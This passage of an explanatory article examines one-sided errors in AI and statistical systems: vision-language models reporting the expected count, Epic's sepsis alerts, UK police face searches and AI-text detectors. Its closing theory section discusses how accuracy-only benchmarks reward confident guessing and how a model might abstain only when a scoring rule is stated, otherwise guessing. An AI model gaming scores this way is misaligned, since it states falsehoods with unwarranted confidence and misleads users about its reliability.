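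Blurring all of the subject except the parts to be counted makes it harder to recognise, but the test is incomplete because a leg or a feather can still identify the animal. Vo and colleagues went further by removing the background or replacing it with something quite different, and for animals they kept little more than the legs. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of predicted wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

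Removing the familiar context turned about half of the lost false positives into correct answers and the other half into different wrong answers, which rose from about 7% to 27% of the total. The models' tendency to give the usual answer had hidden the fact that they were also weak at counting.

The CounterCount warning told models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. With this warning, accuracy on altered pictures reached 53.8%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. If the models had improved just by avoiding the usual answer everywhere, their accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen. The same warning raised human accuracy only from 97.5% to 97.8%, but people had little room to improve and had already seen altered pictures in the trial.

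A stronger hint in VLMBias shows how such a test can mislead. Vo and colleagues showed two models a normal four-legged animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labelled, then told them the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animal legs rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. However, 68 of the 91 test animals had five legs, so a model that always answered "five" would have scored 75%. With the same hint, o4-mini gave the usual number less often, down from 97% of answers to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%.

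**Reasoning.** The CounterCount result comes from a single run of two small and two large models. In VLMBias, the accuracy of models that reason before answering rose to about 40% as their reasoning got longer and then declined, while the share of usual answers kept falling. These figures are correlations, and harder questions may lead to longer reasoning, which would explain the decline even if longer reasoning doesn't reduce accuracy.

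Inspecting pictures more closely seems to help more than reasoning for longer. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, it used them on 30% of the VLMBias questions and got 52% of those right, compared with 25% overall. The model decided when to use the tools, so the difference may partly reflect which questions it used them on.

A vision-language model gives each patch of a picture a weight, called attention, when it produces an answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the counted parts received 35% more weight when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, and in Gemma-3-4B they received 20% more. To test whether the extra weight helped cause the correct answers, Alzahrani and colleagues added log α to the attention scores of the counted parts, which multiplies their weight by α before the model rescales all weights to add up to one. They set α to 2 or 3 in a small share of the model's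 attention units and, in some settings, hid the rest of the picture from those units.

Accuracy rose in all 14 open-weight models. The intervention added nothing to the picture, so some of the evidence must already have been available to the models. The average gain of 3.3 points is a best case, because the researchers gave each model the relevant location in the picture and used the best of 12 settings for it.

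### Whether the model has seen the fifth leg

Another way to check what information a model has is to run a separate, simple classifier on its internal features. Vo and colleagues did this with a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, using thousands of generated images of mammals with four or five legs. The classifier told four legs from five with 95% accuracy using features from the model's image encoder. The full model was right 50% of the time, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

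This suggests that the model takes in the information but does not use it in its answer. However, the classifier has an advantage because it trained on the exact distinction in the test. It may also have learned to spot traces of editing, if only the five-legged pictures had gone through an extra edit. That objection applies less to a comparison with plain rectangles, where the classifier got 99% right and the full model got 66%, which was better than on animals but far below what its features allowed.

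Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, looked for the same gap by asking questions in stages. One picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Language alone suggests volleyball. The researchers selected the cases where four small models gave the same wrong word with and without the picture, then asked the models about each piece of evidence.

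In those cases, the models confirmed that the right activity or object was in the picture 64% to 93% of the time, but rejected the false statement, here that the women were playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time. Fang and colleagues conclude that language can override evidence the model has recognised. But the correct answer was "yes" to the first kind of question and "no" to the second, so a general tendency to say yes would produce the same pattern. Where the picture had corrected the wrong word, the models rejected the false statement 53% to 61% of the time, so this tendency could explain all the results only if it varied between cases.

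### Larger and newer models

Results conflict on how model size affects accuracy. In VLMBias, the larger versions of two open-weight model families gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones. The share rose from 59% to 72% in Pixtral and from 53% to 68% in Qwen2.5-VL. In CounterCount, which tested mostly newer models, larger versions did better in every open-weight family except Gemma 3.

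Training may matter more than size. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) measured how heavily models rely on what language alone would suggest. Larger models in the Qwen3-VL family relied on it less, and Qwen3-VL-8B relied on it much less than two older Qwen models of about the same size. The measure predicts individual errors only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.63 on POPE.

Scores on VLMBias have risen a good deal. The best of the first five models, o4-mini, got 20.25% of the counting questions right, and GPT-5 later got 30.72%. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, scored 60.3% in tests from July 2026. The comparison is approximate, because that figure may include the yes/no questions as well as the counting ones. VLMBias had also been public for over a year, so its pictures could have entered the training data of newer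 models. Even so, Gemini 3.5 Flash got about two in five questions wrong. No one appears to have published VLMBias or CounterCount results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Why SABRE's own scores are so low

The SABRE method produces new tests of this kind automatically. On its main set, six models from 2026 averaged between 17.8% and 31.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 22.3%, compared with 60.3% on VLMBias, largely because of how Lan and colleagues chose the items. They gave every candidate question to Gemini 3.5 Flash and kept only those it got wrong. People then checked the pictures and repaired some of them.

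Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 candidates, and the test keeps the 100 that the first one fails. The first model then scores zero despite 90% accuracy on all 1,000. The second scores 90% if its failures are unrelated to the first model's, and zero if the two fail on the same items. The low scores of the other five models therefore suggest that current models share many failures, but they don't show how often any of them fails on unselected pictures. Strict scoring lowers the figures further, since in half of the set a model gets credit only if it answers four linked questions correctly.

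The pattern of errors within the set is more informative than the totals. In one part of the set, an editing model replaced an expected object in a crowded scene with an unexpected one. For example, it replaced a roll of masking tape in a warehouse with a bagel. The questions were whether each object was visible before and after the change. The table gives the share of wrong answers to the two questions whose correct answer was "no".

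| Model | Expected object, after its removal | Unexpected object, before its arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 33% |
| Grok 4.3 | 93% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 90% | 15% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 6% |

A general tendency to answer yes would raise both columns about equally, but the first is much higher. This suggests that the errors come from expectations about the scene, as on the hardest version of POPE. The selection inflates these rates, most of all for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the difference between the columns is better evidence than either rate alone. The models often reported the new object too. GPT-5.4 correctly reported it in 82% of the edited pictures, but still reported the missing object in 97%.

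### Generated pictures and rare scenes

Most of these pictures come from image generators, which are themselves biased towards the familiar version of an object. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings, the generator often drew four. Human checks remove such failures but can't rule out subtler oddities that cause a model to make mistakes. Lan and colleagues edited 20 real photographs as a control, and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted correctly in 30% of them, against 26% for generated pictures. The 30% represents only six correct answers out of 20, so the true rate for edited photographs could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

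The main CounterCount runs had reasoning switched off, as did the SABRE runs whose settings are listed. Users often leave reasoning on. The four-model test suggests that reasoning would narrow the gap only slightly, but it did not include the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

The experiments also use scenes chosen to be rare. If one picture in 1,000 were altered, a model with the average CounterCount scores would still be right about 91.6% of the time, and its reliance on recall would hardly affect its overall accuracy. That reliance would matter in tasks meant to find unusual cases. For example, if the CounterCount rates for removed parts carried over to a factory inspection for missing components, a model would report the full number of components in about two thirds of the defective products, though no experiment here tests whether the rates would carry over.

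## Observations of deployed systems

False positives are harder to explain in deployed systems than in experiments, where researchers know the right answers and can change one thing at a time. Hospitals and police forces often can't tell which of a model's alarms were false, and their conditions may differ in several ways at once from those in which the developers tested the model. A high number of false alarms can result from a shift in the cases, but also from a low base rate, a badly chosen threshold or unreliable labels, and each of these explanations leads to different predictions.

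| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Low base rate | The TPR and FPR are the same as in development, and only precision is lower |
| Badly chosen threshold | The ROC curve is the same as in development, and another point on it gives acceptable errors |
| Shift in the cases within each class | The TPR or FPR changes at the same threshold, under the same definition of a positive |
| Unreliable labels | The error counts change when reviewers relabel the same cases |

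### Sepsis alerts at Michigan Medicine

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these stays. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other counts in the table are calculated from these totals.

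| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and flagged only 17% of those without it. In signal detection terms, *d′* was 0.51 and *c* was 0.70, so the model discriminated poorly and was biased towards not reporting sepsis. It still made 3.6 false alarms for every miss because about 14 in 15 stays involved no sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so the nurses who answered them must have thought the model far too ready to report sepsis.

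Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, arguing that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would reduce them, but it would also miss more cases. In the two-curve model, raising the threshold to cut the FPR to 5% would leave a TPR of about 13%, while lowering it to find 80% of cases would raise the FPR to about 63%, so the threshold was not the main problem.

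The Michigan researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The base rate does not affect the AUROC, so it cannot explain the gap. The remaining explanations are a shift in the cases, a difference in labels, or both.

Epic labelled sepsis cases using billing codes, while the Michigan team combined surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two groups disagreed about the onset and timing of sepsis.

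The timing of the sepsis label matters because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. If the label dates the sepsis later than the order, the model's prediction counts as correct even though the doctor already suspected the infection. In Michigan, the model alerted for 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

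Applying both definitions to both sets of patients would show how much of the drop in AUROC came from the labels. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) ran a related test on a sepsis model trained at the hospitals that would use it. Its discrimination and precision varied considerably with the definition of sepsis, and its false-positive rate was high. A model can therefore produce many false alarms even at the hospitals where it was trained.

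### Differences between hospitals

Comparisons between hospitals give better evidence of shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model's first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A higher base rate alone would not cause this, so the patients within each class must also have differed. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in sicker patients, which would mean that these hospitals had more hard negatives.

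The 2026 meta-analysis pooled three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so chance accounts for almost none of the variation between sites. According to TechTarget, Epic replied that the review covered mostly first-generation models and that hospitals should validate models locally.

A new setting can also reduce false alarms and increase misses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the first version in two county emergency departments in Houston, also with a threshold of 6. The TPR was 14.7% and the FPR 4.7%, both less than half the Michigan figures. The implied *d′* of 0.63 is close to Michigan's 0.51, so the model separated patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well, but both groups scored lower. Emergency patients may have had fewer test results and treatments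 on record when the model scored them. A change in the definition of sepsis could also explain part of the difference.

Precision was only 7.6% in Houston, compared with 12% in Michigan, even though Houston had the lower false positive rate. The three published rates imply that about 2.6% of the Houston patients had sepsis, and this low base rate partly explains the low precision.

### The second version of the model

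In 2022, Epic released a second version that is based on decision trees and that each health system can tune on its own past patients. According to Epic, organisations with 731 hospitals used it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems that had tuned the updated model. For each health system, the study found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

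| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| FPR | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The AUROCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic measured in its own tests, so the new version did not lose accuracy elsewhere as the first one had.

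The thresholds differ so much that a hospital using another's could miss cases or raise more false alarms. Michigan would miss more than 40% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would raise more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Part of the difference may come from the tuning, which gave each system a slightly different model.

MetroHealth had a lower base rate than Michigan but higher precision, so a low base rate does not explain Michigan's low precision. Michigan's precision would have been about 39% with MetroHealth's false positive rate of 4%. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model finds sepsis that begins outside hospital more easily than sepsis that develops during a stay. Michigan and Oregon, whose sites were specialist referral centres, had more sepsis that developed during a stay.

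At MetroHealth, the base rate explains most of the problem. A model with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 4% would have a precision of 94% if half the patients had sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran the first version silently on the same patients. At a TPR of 60%, its precision ranged from 7% to 14%, compared with 13% to 26% for the second version. The base rates, labels and TPR were also the same, so the additional false alarms came from the older model's weaker discrimination.

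Tuning may not be essential. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version without tuning, at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The TPR was 62%, the FPR 12.4% and the precision 14.5%, with a base rate of 3.3%. These figures are within or near the range of the tuned models. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, found that a sepsis model from Duke Health kept its performance in the emergency departments of a community health system.

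Precision also depends on the unit of counting. The table counts each visit once. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted every 15-minute score separately and treated an alert as correct only if sepsis began within four hours. By that measure, staff would have had to assess 24 to 69 alerts to find a correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

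The published TPR of 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model cannot give a reliable score that early without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the TPR there falls to about 42%.

### When care changes and the model does not

The mix of cases can also shift within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the first version's alerts as COVID-19 arrived, with the threshold fixed at 6. The average daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

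Over the same six weeks, the number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations. If only patients without alerts had left, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14%. The actual share rose further because the number of alerts also increased, from 953 a day to 1,363, so the remaining patients must have had higher scores.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been correct. A severe viral infection that damages the organs can meet a clinical definition of sepsis, but many hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial infections. To find out whether the false positive rate rose, reviewers would have to apply the same definition of sepsis to patients from before and after the change.

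Risk scores can also become inaccurate as treatment improves. If fewer patients with a given set of features die than in the past, a score that keeps its old probabilities will predict too many deaths. This is an example of calibration drift, the gradual loss of agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and actual outcomes.

Suppose a score correctly assigns a 40% risk of death to each of 100 surgical patients and a 2% risk to each of another 900, and the hospital flags the first group. Better care then halves every patient's risk.

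| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths | 58 | 58 |
| Actual deaths, flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Actual deaths, other patients | 18 | 9 |
| TPR | 69% | 69% |
| FPR | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |

The score now predicts twice as many deaths as occur, although the patients' features have not changed. This is concept shift, and the label-shift formula would lower the flagged patients' estimated risk from 40% to about 24%, when their actual risk is 20%. Flores and colleagues note that outcomes that develop later often need other methods, such as survival analysis. If care had deteriorated instead, the same score would predict too few deaths.

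A score can also appear to drift because staff act on it. When an alert leads doctors to save a patient who would have died, it is recorded as a false positive. Sepsis labels can be wrong in the other direction. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had organ dysfunction and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A false alarm that prompts unnecessary treatment can therefore be recorded as a true positive, and untreated sepsis is not counted as sepsis. The recorded sepsis rate did not change significantly after the second version was introduced, which suggests that any such effect was small, though the first version had already been prompting staff.

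Hiding the alerts for a random group of patients would separate these effects, because deaths in that group would reflect the risk without the model's influence. Hospitals that rely on a model may be unwilling to do this. The four health systems in the 2026 study considered it infeasible to run both versions silently.

### Police searches for faces

British police use face-matching software to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people at police stations. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month with pictures from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbells. The software scores how similar each stored photograph is to the submitted one and lists the best matches above a threshold.

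The National Physical Laboratory tested the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, in *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025. It searched for pictures of 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies, in a test database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914. Because the laboratory knew who each volunteer was, its labels are much more reliable than those in the sepsis studies.

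In this test, a false positive is a search that returns at least one person above the threshold when the person searched for isn't in the database. The last four columns give the share of such searches.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
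| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. The difference between Black and White women is much too large to be due to chance, but the ratio of about 100 to 1 is imprecise because the standard error for White women is as large as their rate.

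At 0.90, the software also missed some groups more often than others, failing to return the right person in 2% of searches for Asian volunteers, 9% for White volunteers and 13% for Black volunteers. Asian volunteers had more false positives than White volunteers but fewer misses, as one would expect if the software simply gave their faces higher scores. Their results at 0.80 resemble those of White volunteers at 0.75. Black volunteers had more of both kinds of error than White volunteers. Their false positives were mainly for women, and the miss rate was highest for Black men, at 17%.

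A low base rate cannot explain these differences, because it affects neither rate. The threshold determines how many false positives there are, but it is the same for everyone, so the differences between groups must come from how the software scores faces. Too few examples of some groups in the training data could be the cause, but the laboratory's results cannot confirm this because it assessed only the software's outputs. Retraining the same software on a balanced set of faces would test this directly.

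Other software does better on the same pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the intended replacement and found a range of thresholds with no errors of either kind. Outside that range, error rates again differed between groups. At a threshold low enough to give a 5% false-positive rate overall, the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. At a much higher threshold, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its own product had also greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

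### The threshold the police chose

According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software returns a match in over 99% of searches where the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If the Home Office took its figure from this test, police use a setting at which the group differences are large.

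Wilding and Boffey also report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

Police lost three quarters of their matches at the higher threshold, whereas raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in the laboratory's test lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Most of the matches police lost may have been false. Alternatively, many may have been correct but scored low because street pictures are much worse than the sharp, full-face pictures used in the test. In that case, the shift in image quality would have caused the supposedly safer threshold to miss correct matches. Following up a sample of the lost matches would show which explanation is right.

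The size of the database also limits what the test can predict. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so each search has many more opportunities for a false match. For the same reason, the replacement software's perfect score may not hold in national searches.

The main risk of a false positive is to the person whose stored photograph comes up, who may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if the pictures police submit had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, White men would make up 29% of the false top matches, compared with 69% of arrests among the six groups. Black women would make up 9% of the false top matches, compared with 1% of arrests. White men would still outnumber Black women among the false matches because police would search for White men much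 more often. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the software's bias.

The Home Office responded that trained staff check every possible match and that a match is not evidence. It said police had reissued their guidance, the replacement software would go through operational testing in early 2026, and the Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

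In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that the software still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian. Inspectors also found that some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence, and that some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The human checks are therefore weaker in practice than the Home Office's description suggests. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. Earlier in November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

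Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for wanted people, shows that most alerts can be correct even when the base rate is low. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. Precision was high, although very few passers-by are wanted, because the FPR was only 0.0003%. These figures do not include wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that in an earlier laboratory test of NEC software, false positives increased and significant group differences appeared as the threshold fell to 0.58 and 0.56.

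### Human essays that detectors call AI-written

Schools and universities use software to detect AI-written text. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that such detectors flagged essays by non-native English writers far more often than essays by native writers. People wrote all the essays, so every flag was a false positive and the difference was not due to the base rate of AI-written text.

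The usual way of choosing a threshold shows how a shift could produce this result. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a detector that passes a text through a language model and scores the model's internal features. The researchers set the threshold using a separate sample of human-written texts, choosing the lowest value that no more than a fixed share of them, say 5%, exceed. They limit false positives because a false accusation of cheating can do serious harm, but the limit applies to writers who resemble those in the sample.

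Suppose the scores of human texts follow a normal distribution. A 5% false positive limit then puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. If essays by one group of writers score one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread, 26% of them will exceed the threshold. If that group makes up a tenth of all writers and the others keep the 5% rate, the overall rate is only 7%, so the problem would be hard to detect from the overall rate alone.

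A stricter threshold would produce fewer false positives in this group but miss more AI-written text. If AI-written texts scored three units above ordinary human ones on average, reducing the group's false positive rate to 5% would raise the share of AI texts missed from 9% to 36%. The trade-off can look different in benchmark tests, where researchers often choose the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which gives the two error rates equal weight.

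A detector may wrongly flag non-native writers' essays because its threshold is poorly set or because its scores no longer distinguish those essays from AI text. To tell which, testers would need essays known to be human-written, such as ones written under supervision, and AI texts of the same length on the same topics. A separate threshold for non-native writers could fix the problem if it separated their essays from the AI texts, but not if the scores overlapped heavily.

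### Spider webs that look like people

Wildlife researchers use automatic cameras that can take millions of pictures, and software to pick out those with animals or people. Kim (2024), writing on the conservation-technology forum WILDLABS, describes a large detector, with about 59 million parameters, that reported people where a strand of spider web or a streak of rain crossed the picture. Better models made this mistake less often, but sometimes made it with very high confidence.

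According to Kim, the model had in effect learned a shortcut, recognising a person as a roughly vertical shape with a lump on top and parts sticking out at the sides. Kim proposes adding pictures of other upright objects, such as bags combined with broom handles, as examples without people.

A reply on the forum cites a 2018 study that found image-recognition networks make little use of an object's overall shape and rely more on texture and short stretches of outline. If this detector works the same way, the streaks may have matched the edge of an arm or a leg instead of a whole figure. Cutting up a streak and rearranging its pieces would test this. If the detector still reported a person, overall shape would not be the cause.

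Distribution shift is a plausible cause, since web strands close to the lens are probably rare in ordinary photographs of people. But Kim gives no count of false alarms, missed people or empty pictures. With a million empty pictures, even a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms, enough for a user to notice a pattern. Adding web-like streaks to pictures that the detector had judged correctly, with and without people, would show whether the streaks raise the false positive rate and whether they also make the detector miss people.

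## Theory of optimising against an imperfect score

A deployed model's one-sided errors can come from the cases it receives, such as patients, custody photographs and essays. They can also come from the score that developers optimise, even when that score is plain accuracy.

### When guessing is free

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, and the same score otherwise.

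Now suppose a wrong answer loses *L* points. A guess with probability *c* of being right earns *c* − (1 − *c*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *c* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). A tester who wants answers only when confidence exceeds *t* should therefore set the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. If there is no penalty, the best strategy is to answer everything, which produces false positives. A penalty of 9 points makes it better to withhold even an answer with an 85% chance of being right, and most of those abstentions are misses.

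Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that accuracy scoring helps explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5. The researchers also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

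### Where the false statements start

Kalai and colleagues have a separate theory of why models produce falsehoods in the first place. It concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and assumes that this text contains no errors.

The theory relates writing to judging. Take a set of plausible texts, of which *V* are valid and *E* are false. Half the items in a judging task come from the training text, and the other half are false texts drawn at random. The language model can serve as the judge if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model would generate it with a probability above 1/*E*. Kalai and colleagues prove that

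share of generated texts that are false ≥ 2 × judging error − *V*/*E* − δ.

The ratio *V*/*E* is small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training text above the 1/*E* threshold and the share of the model's output above it. The usual pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero.

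Both kinds of judging error lead to false statements. A false positive is a false text above the threshold. Each such text makes up 1/(2*E*) of the judging task, but the model generates it with probability above 1/*E*, more than twice as much. A miss is a valid text below the threshold. If the training data puts 10% of its probability on such texts, a calibrated model must also put about 10% of its output below the threshold. The valid texts there have a combined probability of at most *V*/*E*, so false texts must make up the rest of that 10%.

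A model can't avoid errors in judging facts that follow no pattern, such as a birthday that the training text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such facts are using Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some allowances, the largest of which shrinks as the number of training examples grows, so the guaranteed minimum error rate in this case is about 18% with 100 million examples and 8% with a million.

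Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which fits the theory because capitals appear many times in the training text. Book and article references also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such references poorly, so facts seen once are not the only source of error.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, in which each question includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. They tried this on SimpleQA with four models and a check against false answers. The model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

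| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

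The check raises every model's score when the question states the rule, but it lowers every score under ordinary accuracy scoring, so a developer who selects on accuracy would reject it.

The experiment supports the penalty more clearly than it supports stating the rule. In the second column, a penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the rule made the models abstain more, which is probably why Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22. In the third column, the researchers used a different check that picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so the comparison is not like for like. The models also adjusted too little. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

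It is also unclear how well such training would generalise. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt includes a scoring rule and keep guessing otherwise.

The lower bound does not make false statements inevitable in a finished product. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, which the theorem allows because such a model has a large δ, and training after pretraining can move a model in that direction. The claim that leaderboards keep false statements common is an argument about incentives. The experiment shows which version of a model would score higher, but not how developers choose between versions. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than o4-mini's.

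### Picking the best of many answers

Developers also use scores to select. A model writes several answers, a scorer rates them, and the system keeps the one with the highest rating. Suppose the answers' true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. Quality and error then contribute equally to the variation in scores, so the expected quality of an answer is half its score. In general, the expected quality is the score multiplied by

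variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

| Answers drawn | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

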